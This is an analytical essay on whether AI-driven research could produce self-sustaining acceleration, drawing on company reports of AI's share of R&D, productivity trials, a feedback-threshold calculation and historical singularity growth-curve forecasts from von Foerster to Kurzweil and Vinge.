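The reply works if researchers can learn what they need from tests of a fixed difficulty. It fails if they have to test ideas at the full size of the latest models, because a full-size run uses the same chips for the same time however good the algorithm is. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the second view. They found that algorithmic progress had been faster at large scale than at small scale, which suggests that many improvements help only when a lot of computing is available. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this view with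 the formula C = min(A, T)·T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further algorithmic progress adds nothing, and capability stays at T² until somebody builds more chips.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. Their basic model implied that they can do so easily. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, the two instead looked like complements, each of little use without the other.

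A direct experiment would be better. A company could randomly give some of its teams extra staff and others extra computing, then compare their progress, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

### Shares, speed-ups and acceleration

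The value of r remains uncertain, but AI companies have begun to report what their own models contribute. These reports mix up three quantities: the share of the work that AI does, the resulting speed-up, and the growth of that speed-up.

If a project takes people 100 days and AI instantly does 80 days' worth of the work, the project takes 20 days, a fivefold speed-up. If AI does only 26 days' worth, the speed-up is 1.35-fold. Automating one more day of work adds little to the speed-up at first, but much more when little human work remains. If people must spend days checking the AI's work, the speed-up is lower than the share of work automated suggests.

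AI can speed up progress without making the growth rate keep rising. If algorithms would have tripled in efficiency each year and AI doubles the pace, their efficiency will increase ninefold each year instead. That is an enormous change, but growth is still exponential if the speed-up stays at two.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold for self-amplifying progress as a reproduction number, like k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. This number can pass 1 before anybody notices faster progress, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, if people keep adding money and chips.

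### How much of the work does AI do?

The highest figures are for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how coding agents had taken over much of the programming at the company. *RSI Is the New AGI*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the report, states that Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of the Claude Code agent. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

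Lines of code are a poor measure of research. An agent may write three hundred lines where a careful engineer would write fifty, and a line that launches an experiment counts the same as one that fixes a chart label. Researchers also do more than write code. If coding took up half their time, making it instant would only double their speed.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". By this measure, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. A model might rate other models' contributions too generously, or the raters might have changed along with the work. If the 26 per cent figure is accurate and the remaining work continued at the same pace, the speed-up would be at most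 1.35 times.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference, or running models that write code for its staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The figure shows how much computing OpenAI thinks is worth using for AI assistance, but it doesn't measure how much research the company got in return.

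Favaro and Clark also assessed AI's judgement by comparing Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64 per cent of the time. These decisions about what to try next are part of what people usually mean by research taste, which sceptics expect AI to lack for longest. But choosing well at one point in a project is much easier than running the whole project.

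*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on whole projects. The researchers gave agents questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate. They do show how an index of automated work could be high even when the output is inadequate, because by most measures the agents had done all the work.

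### How much faster does the work go?

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to decide at random when people may use it. Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. After the study, they still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

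The tools in that trial are now old, and METR's follow-up got different results. Developers from the first study who took part again were about 18 per cent quicker with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent quicker, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The follow-up probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, because many developers had become so used to AI that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR said it would change the design to address this.

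The first trial's most relevant finding today is the gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times, because almost all the more recent figures are self-reported estimates. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain in the system card for Mythos Preview, the company's document on the model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate but think the upward trend in such reports is clear.

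Even if the fourfold gain for researchers is accurate, it would make research only about 1.6 times as fast under the middle row of the earlier table, where researchers account for a third of the inputs. That would be consistent with the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. Individual engineers can therefore be right that their work has changed completely, even if the company's overall progress has changed much less.

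On the optimisation problems in recent system cards, agents working alone generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they usually fail on complex debugging problems. Optimisation suits them because the computer can score each attempt immediately, and an agent can make thousands of attempts.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a long-running contest in which programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as they can. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, though it called this number very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record set in March 2026, enough to buy a gain of about 4 per cent at the human rate. The agents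 made only small contributions.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent of this kind to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will be very productive on an untouched tree and nearly useless on one that people have already picked. The same agent could therefore produce impressive gains on a new problem and almost none on the speedrun. The first months of automated research may also lead people to expect too much of the following years, unless better agents can find the harder improvements.

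### Is the speed-up growing fast enough?

Cunningham and colleagues put these pieces together in a calculation. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", because some people use it for any feedback at all and others only for full automation. They ask instead whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the number of people and the amount of training compute stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

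returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first number is r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1.

The third number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, doubling the training compute has added about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, since either change doubles the useful computation in a training run. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which makes the number 6.5.

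There is almost no direct evidence for the second number, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for the loop to just sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate would double research effort. With r at 1, the extra effort would then double efficiency once more.

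The paper estimates the gain so far by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time of the older model had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI, so the paper assumes no gain for that date. For the present, it uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

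At 9 per cent, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to a little over half of another doubling. This feedback is large, but it dies away unless people keep adding resources. The 9 per cent figure is on the high side because it relies on a self-reported gain and treats researchers' productivity as all of research effort. With the 1.6-fold figure instead, the estimate would be about 3 per cent per point.

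This result is uncertain because it depends heavily on r. If r were 1.8 instead of 1, 9 per cent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and 1.8 is well within Davidson and Houlden's range. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would give an r of about 2.1. However, that estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. Tenfold growth alone would add about 15 ECI points a year, or about 20 points in the time between the two Claude models. Claude gained only 16, even though training compute was presumably growing as well.

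The other weak point is that 9 per cent is an average. If almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last 8 points rather than the first 8, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the response is probably increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot exclude "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

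An acceleration might also be short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by just under half. Other parts have ceilings. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress meets the condition only for a while.

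They also describe a narrow version, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks a computer can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, but little at anything else. This would be a true acceleration by the formula, but people outside software and mathematics might hardly notice it.

The main calculation leaves out money, which strengthens the feedback. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data for the next models. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. This loop is slower than the software one because data centres take time to build.

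Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He looked at how OpenAI's successive models had performed on real research tasks and read the results as flat. If he is right, the newer models are adding little to the part of the loop that matters most, however much of the code they write. This is good evidence against an explosion already under way, but weaker evidence about the next few years. Models often fail at a kind of task for several generations and then improve quickly, and a test that counts only complete successes does not measure partial progress.

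The most recent statement comes from Anthropic, which has a large financial interest in the answer. The company filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

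A week later Anthropic amended the document. The company now warns that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic bases the warning on internal assessments of future models. It has not judged any current model to be over the threshold, but it is still evaluating the data.

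A prospectus is an awkward source for a claim like this. Its risk section exists partly to protect the company from lawsuits, which encourages the company to mention anything that might happen, and investors may find this risk attractive. But Anthropic also made the unflattering admission that it had not always promptly noticed significant accelerations in its own development and might miss the next one too. Outsiders would probably notice later still, because they cannot see how the company divides its computing between experiments, training and AI researchers.

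## Do long-run growth curves point to a singularity?

Estimates of population and economic output go back thousands of years and are public, unlike the internal figures of AI companies. Several researchers have fitted curves to these estimates, and some curves reach infinity in the twenty-first century. The argument from trends is that growth has sped up for most of history, so people should expect a further, much larger speed-up.

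### Doomsday on a Friday

The most famous of these curves ran out in November 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

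N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola 1/(T − t), so population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The population estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 per cent. The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way for the date, so the exact day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) says that the day was von Foerster's birthday.

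The paper also proposed a mechanism. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people, who can communicate, form coalitions against nature instead, so a larger population lives better and grows by a higher percentage each year. In their equation, dN/dt is proportional to N^2.01, which is Moravec's equation with p just above 2.

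The formula gives about 26.6 billion people for the start of 2020, when the real number was a little under 8 billion. For the middle of 2023 it gives 54 billion, while the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses is 8.062 billion.

Sources disagree about when world population departed from the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence from the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) from around 1993. Both dates can be right. The formula implies a growth rate of 1.7 per cent a year in 1968, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The real rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and has since halved. Population therefore grew faster than the formula implies in the 1960s. Its growth rate dropped below the formula's during the 1970s, but the population itself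 stayed above the curve until the early 1990s.

The rate fell because the growth of earlier centuries had come mostly from fewer deaths. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, better medicine, hygiene and food production let more children survive, but parents were not having more babies. Once they could expect their children to live, parents had fewer of them, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities.

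Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death", but also that halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, would hold the population steady. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Von Foerster's group expected such a fall to need a deliberate control mechanism, perhaps with heavy taxes on large families, but much of it came from couples' own decisions.

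The formula also fitted the past less well than it seemed to in 1960. Von Foerster's paper claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Using newer data, Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola fits only the period from 1700 to 2000 and puts the singularity in 2030. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. The industrial revolution brought the date forward by eleven centuries, and nothing in the earlier curve indicated that this would happen.

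A growth curve can forecast poorly even without an infinity. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, whereas the United Nations expects 10.3 billion in 2084. Head Topics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026* puts the present population at about 8.3 billion, already above his peak, although the World Bank series he fitted gives slightly lower figures than the UN's.

### More people, more ideas

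Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a better explanation than von Foerster's vague one about coalitions. It covers a million years and has two parts. The first is that more people have more ideas. Everyone can use an idea at the same time, so each one benefits the whole population. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.

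The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology produces more food, more children survive, and population rises until income per person is back at subsistence, so population follows technology. Together, the two parts imply that population (N) grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size. This makes dN/dt proportional to N², so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer tested this on societies that lost contact with one another when rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have advanced faster, and they did. By 1500 Eurasia had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The test is clever, but it covers only four regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could domesticate.

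The Malthusian half of the model stopped working when richer parents began to have fewer children. People still had ideas and output still grew, but extra output no longer produced extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and this change in birth rates together explain why growth accelerated over 10,000 years and why income per person in the leading economies has risen at a steady rate for the last 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that models in which ideas get harder to find are consistent with growth not having sped up since 1880.

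If this explanation is right, the old feedback would return if output could again be turned into researchers, for example by buying chips and running AI on them. Growth would then accelerate if the condition in the growth equation were met. Kremer's million years of data support the claim that the feedback can be strong, but they contain no information about whether or when machines can replace the missing people.

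### Three steps or one curve?

Growth in economic output slowed later than population growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that from year 1 to 1973, world output grew in proportion to 1/(T − t)², an even steeper curve than population followed. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of output took, starting with 1,000 years for the one that ended in the year 1000. The next doublings, up to 1975, took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The doubling after that took 20 years, and the latest has taken longer still.

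A list like this could come from a smooth hyperbola or from a few separate periods of steady growth. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took the second view and fitted three exponentials, which he called hunting, farming and industry, to two million years of world output. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives their doubling times as 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years because, in Hanson's fit, industry has not yet fully taken over from farming.

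Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and output rose a few hundredfold in each before the next began. If the pattern repeated, a new mode would start within about a century and the economy would double every week or two. Hanson's candidate for the new mode was a society of emulated human minds. Output never becomes infinite in this model, and a century of steady growth is normal.

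Hanson wrote only that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode, and even that may be too strong, since three modes give only two transitions to generalise from. In an earlier version, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson took the present doubling time to be 15 years and expected the next one to be between a month and four years. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary, but people would still have time to react, which they would not if it doubled every week.

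Roodman's 2020 model of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adds random shocks such as plagues and wars to the smooth curve, and their effects carry forward. He hoped that randomness would make infinite GWP possible rather than inevitable. But when he simulated 10,000 futures from 2019, the median one reached infinity in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The estimated chance of no explosion was 1 in 10^69.

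That number describes the model and is very weak evidence about the world. Roodman acknowledges that his ranges don't allow for the model having the wrong form, and his own check suggests that it does. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared the next real figure with the simulated ones. If the model were right, the real figures would be scattered evenly among the simulations. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of them, because the industrial revolution was too sudden for a smooth curve. All four figures since 1990 were low, because recent growth has been slower than the model predicts.

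The early data are also poor. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is an estimate of four million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who had built one of these models, apparently Roodman, doubted that the mathematics gives more insight than a verbal argument when the data are so bad.

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, because in his equations each innovation spreads around the world at once, while real ones take time. When he added to the model natural resources that growth uses up, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests, and could move sharply in either direction.

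Roodman (2026) reports the same median year, 2047, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He contrasts this with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. Under an earlier version of the model, there was an even chance that the economy would be growing by 30 per cent a year by 2043. It grew by less than 4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, so if the model is right, growth will have to accelerate soon and very quickly.

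### Nordhaus looks for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus examined what an economy approaching a singularity would look like, rather than extending a growth curve to predict a date. His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace other inputs, above all labour. If it is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on computers as computers get cheaper, and the economy's growth rate increasingly follows that of computing. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the inputs that improve slowly limit overall growth.

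In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the number of workers constant, let information capital improve by 10 per cent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth changed little for decades, then soared after about 70 years. Wages soared too, because labour's share of output shrank more slowly than output grew. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus's economic singularity therefore doesn't require recursive self-improvement, or even superintelligence.

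He then proposed six tests and applied them to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them, along with other indicators. The table gives its results as of 1 July 2026.

| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Left out; hard to measure in time |
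| Productivity growth rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Left out; could go either way |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | Left out; hard to measure |

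Nordhaus counted a growth rate above 20 per cent a year as a singularity. He extended the two positive trends and found that the economy would need about a century or more to reach that rate. That estimate is weaker than the tests themselves, because the early decades of his own simulation look ordinary, and a straight line drawn through them would have put the take-off much too late.

Of the Stanford lab's twelve indicators, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six showed none either way. The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence. Even the two strong results are less dramatic than they sound, because the lab compares recent values with a trend that it holds flat from 2010. An indicator that keeps rising as it did before can therefore be rated "strong", as happened with capital's share of income and the share of software and research in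 business assets. Growth in output and productivity, where an explosion would have to appear, was close to normal.

A rise in productivity growth would not settle the question either. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that output per hour also rises when companies cut surplus hours after a disruption, even without new technology.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

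Ray Kurzweil's trend is about technology itself. His "law of accelerating returns", set out in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near*, holds that each stage of biological or technological evolution creates the tools for the next, which therefore arrives sooner. Any single technology follows an S-curve. As it levels off, people have more reason to look for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve. Kurzweil's chart of calculations per dollar rises continuously through five such technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits.

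Ray Kurzweil thinks the growth rate itself rises, which makes the curve a double exponential, so nothing becomes infinite in 2045. He chose that year because he calculated that the machine intelligence created in it would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, and a different multiple would have given a different year.

His broadest evidence is a plot of "paradigm shifts", from the origin of life through the first mammals and the invention of farming to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both scales are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps get shorter towards the present.

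Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that such a plot would point to "now" whenever someone drew it. For example, suppose a historian in any century lists one important event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of the time between that event and the historian, so the points form a straight line that runs out at the historian's own date. People remember the recent past in more detail, and that alone would produce this kind of list.

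Kurzweil replies that he did not choose the events. He plotted fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found the same trend in all of them. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but not Kelly's objection, because the people who made the lists lived at about the same time and would share the same bias towards recent events. Kelly's objection doesn't apply to von Foerster's curve, which used data up to 1958 and pointed to a date 69 years later. Later data could therefore test the curve, and they showed it was wrong.

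Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose compilation of milestones Kurzweil had used, thinks Kurzweil mistakes logistic (S-shaped) curves for exponential ones. The growth rate of a logistic quantity is only 1 per cent below that of a pure exponential when the quantity has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 10 per cent below at 10 per cent of the ceiling. Early data therefore cannot show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. They disagree about whether the S-curves of successive technologies together form part of a larger S-curve, and five paradigms of computing are too few to decide it.

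Modis also proposed a test of the exponential trend. In 2021 he calculated that, if it were right, the previous twenty years should have contained five milestones as important as the internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the structure of DNA. He found none. The large language model may turn out to be one, since few people in 1950 knew how much the transistor would matter. But if people need decades of hindsight to recognise a milestone, then the most recent points on Kurzweil's plot, which extend the trend to the present, are unreliable too.

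The larger gap in Kurzweil's argument is between computing and the rest of the economy. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970. Kurzweil admits the difficulty in his 2024 book. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes him calling it a great economic mystery that measured productivity growth has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s. One possible explanation is that most of the economy still depends on inputs that do not improve as fast as chips.

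### The dated forecasts

Some of the main authors committed themselves to dates, which makes it possible to check them.

| Author | Forecast | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power equal to a human brain in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Met, if his estimate of the brain's computing power is right |
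| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030 | The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence; the range to 2030 is still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine that passes a demanding Turing test, in which it must converse like a person, by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |

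Moravec's forecast did best because it extended a measurable quantity. But its success depends on his estimate that a brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, which an ordinary desktop computer can now match. Nordhaus used an estimate 100,000 times higher, and by that standard the supercomputer forecast failed. The other forecasts also required a guess about when enough hardware would produce intelligence. Hardware curves don't show this, and Good didn't use a curve at all.

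A missed date does not refute the feedback argument, but a forecast is of little use if its date can always move. Vinge at least said when he would be surprised. Kurzweil went further in 2002 and bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Language models can already pass short versions of the test, but the bet's rules require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours.

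## Why would the aftermath be unpredictable?

Even a forecaster who correctly predicted the year superhuman intelligence would arrive might have no idea what would happen the year after. There are three arguments for this. The speed argument is that too much would happen in too little time. The ability argument is that people would understand superhuman minds no better than animals understand people. The logical argument is that anyone who could predict every decision of a better decision-maker could make the same decisions, and so would be just as good. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they have different weaknesses, and none of them establishes a limit on prediction that evidence could never change.

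### How far is five generations?

Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century. A forecaster would then have to foresee a million years' worth of change to say anything about 2100.

Suppose forecasters can see five generations of technology ahead. They know what is in the laboratories now and what it might lead to, but after the fifth generation everything depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. The table shows how far ahead in time they can see as the generations get shorter.

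| Length of a generation | Time covered by five generations | Generations in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 years | 5 |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 20 |
| 1 month | 5 months | 120 |
| 1 week | 5 weeks | about 520 |

The forecasters are equally skilled in the first and last rows, but the period they can forecast shrinks from ten years to five weeks. It shrinks further if the generations keep getting shorter within that period. In Yudkowsky's four-year example, where each design cycle takes half as long as the one before, the first five generations take nearly four years, but the five after the fourth generation take only about three months.

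The weak point is the assumption that people can forecast a fixed number of generations ahead. The number depends on what they are forecasting. Nobody in 1975 could have described the chips of 2005, but Moore's law gave a fair idea of how many transistors they would have, fifteen doublings ahead. The number also depends on how errors accumulate. Suppose a forecaster typically gets the gain from each generation wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and after 120 generations the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 7. If they all go in the same direction, because the forecaster has misunderstood what drives progress, it is wrong by a factor of about three billion.

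People's foresight is already limited, and faster progress only reduces how many years ahead they can predict. In a July 1998 post to the Extropians' mailing list, Sullivan pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998.

Hanson made a similar point that September. He thought most people would agree that a billion years of improving technology could produce minds and a world that are very hard to envision now. He found it radical for Vinge to claim that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. If Hanson is right, the speed argument is only as strong as the case for runaway growth. In a takeoff that lasted decades, people could revise their forecasts as each generation of AI arrived.

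### Whose horizon is it?

A forecaster who became faster or more intelligent along with the technology would not lose the ability to predict the future in this way. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that approaching the singularity would amplify people's intelligence, and with it their ability to imagine what comes next. The singularity would then always be in the future.

In 1997, Bostrom objected when another member of a mailing list defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. On that definition, the singularity is relative to an observer at a particular moment. It would not happen for someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even in the middle of an explosion of computing power. Bostrom suggested calling the point where prediction fails "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion.

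In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge accepted that "horizon" was the more proper word for a person who becomes greater than human. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he doubted that such a person would remain the same person. A child could be described as an enhanced four-cell embryo, but the change is so great that it seems wrong to say the embryo has merely moved towards its horizon. He also considered distributed computer systems, whose processes are far less stable than people. If some of those processes had human abilities or better, the idea of a lasting self might not apply to them.

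This is a reasonable answer to whether "we" would reach the other side, but it has little to do with whether anyone can predict what is there. Lorrey's receding horizon also would not help people who have to decide beforehand, because the enhanced forecasters would arrive too late to advise them.

### The wall in front of the writers

Vinge came to the ability argument by trying and failing to write a story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, quotes his account. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell sent it back with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

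Vinge had already said in his *Omni* column that all science fiction writers were in trouble, and in 1993 he wrote that they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even an empire confined to the solar system now seemed to belong to a time after humans. He expected other creative workers to face the same difficulty, and mentioned comic-book writers who worried about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce any visual effect.

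Campbell was probably right about the story, but novelists need to know much more about a superhuman than forecasters do. A novelist has to write the superhuman's thoughts and conversation, and readers will notice if these are only as clever as the author. A forecaster may need to know only whether the superhuman will want the same land or electricity as people.

Authors can write some characters who are cleverer than they are. A detective can solve a case in a minute because the author spent a month inventing it and knew the answer from the beginning. This method works for a mind that is like the author's but faster, though not for one that would have ideas the author could never have.

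According to Sullivan, Vinge had in mind a point at which science-fiction writers can't imagine any possible futures at all. Merely being wrong about the future, as they often are, does them no harm. Sullivan didn't think they had reached that point, since people can imagine plenty of possible futures and some may come close to the truth, even if nobody knows in advance which ones. Still, his distinction shows how ambitious the ability argument is. It implies that the right future wouldn't be on forecasters' list of possibilities, whereas the speed argument implies only that they would pick the wrong one from the list.

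### Faster minds and stranger minds

Whether that is plausible depends on which of Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind is meant. A weakly superhuman mind, which is like a human mind but faster, is strange mainly because of its speed. If it ran a million times as fast as a person, it would live through a year in about half a minute, and through more than 19,000 years in a week. Vinge guessed that it would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time.

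In a September 1998 post that Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge put uploads, human minds running as software, in this category if they only sped up. They would be superhuman to the outside world but "would not become much greater within themselves". Even if they were immortal, they would remain within the limits of their original design.

Minds like these could be hard to predict for the same reason history is, and they would live through 19,000 years of it every week. Their ambitions and mistakes would still be human, so an outsider could presumably learn something about them from psychology and economics. Weak superhumanity therefore supports the speed argument but adds almost nothing to the ability argument.

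The ability argument requires strong superhumanity, a mind different in kind from a human one. Vinge admitted that such a mind was hard to describe precisely, but he thought that thinking about it would produce the best guesses about the aftermath. He imagined minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech. Much of human morality assumes separate people with fixed boundaries, and he doubted that ideas of good and evil based on that assumption would survive.

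Vinge suggested that people could understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand people. This analogy assumes that intelligence falls on a single scale and that every creature is baffled by anything far enough above it.

Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything, including other goldfish. People have a general ability to form and communicate abstract ideas, and a species may cross that threshold only once. After crossing it, a mind could grasp higher minds at least in outline, if somebody explained them slowly enough. If so, the goldfish's failure is very weak evidence about whether people would understand posthumans.

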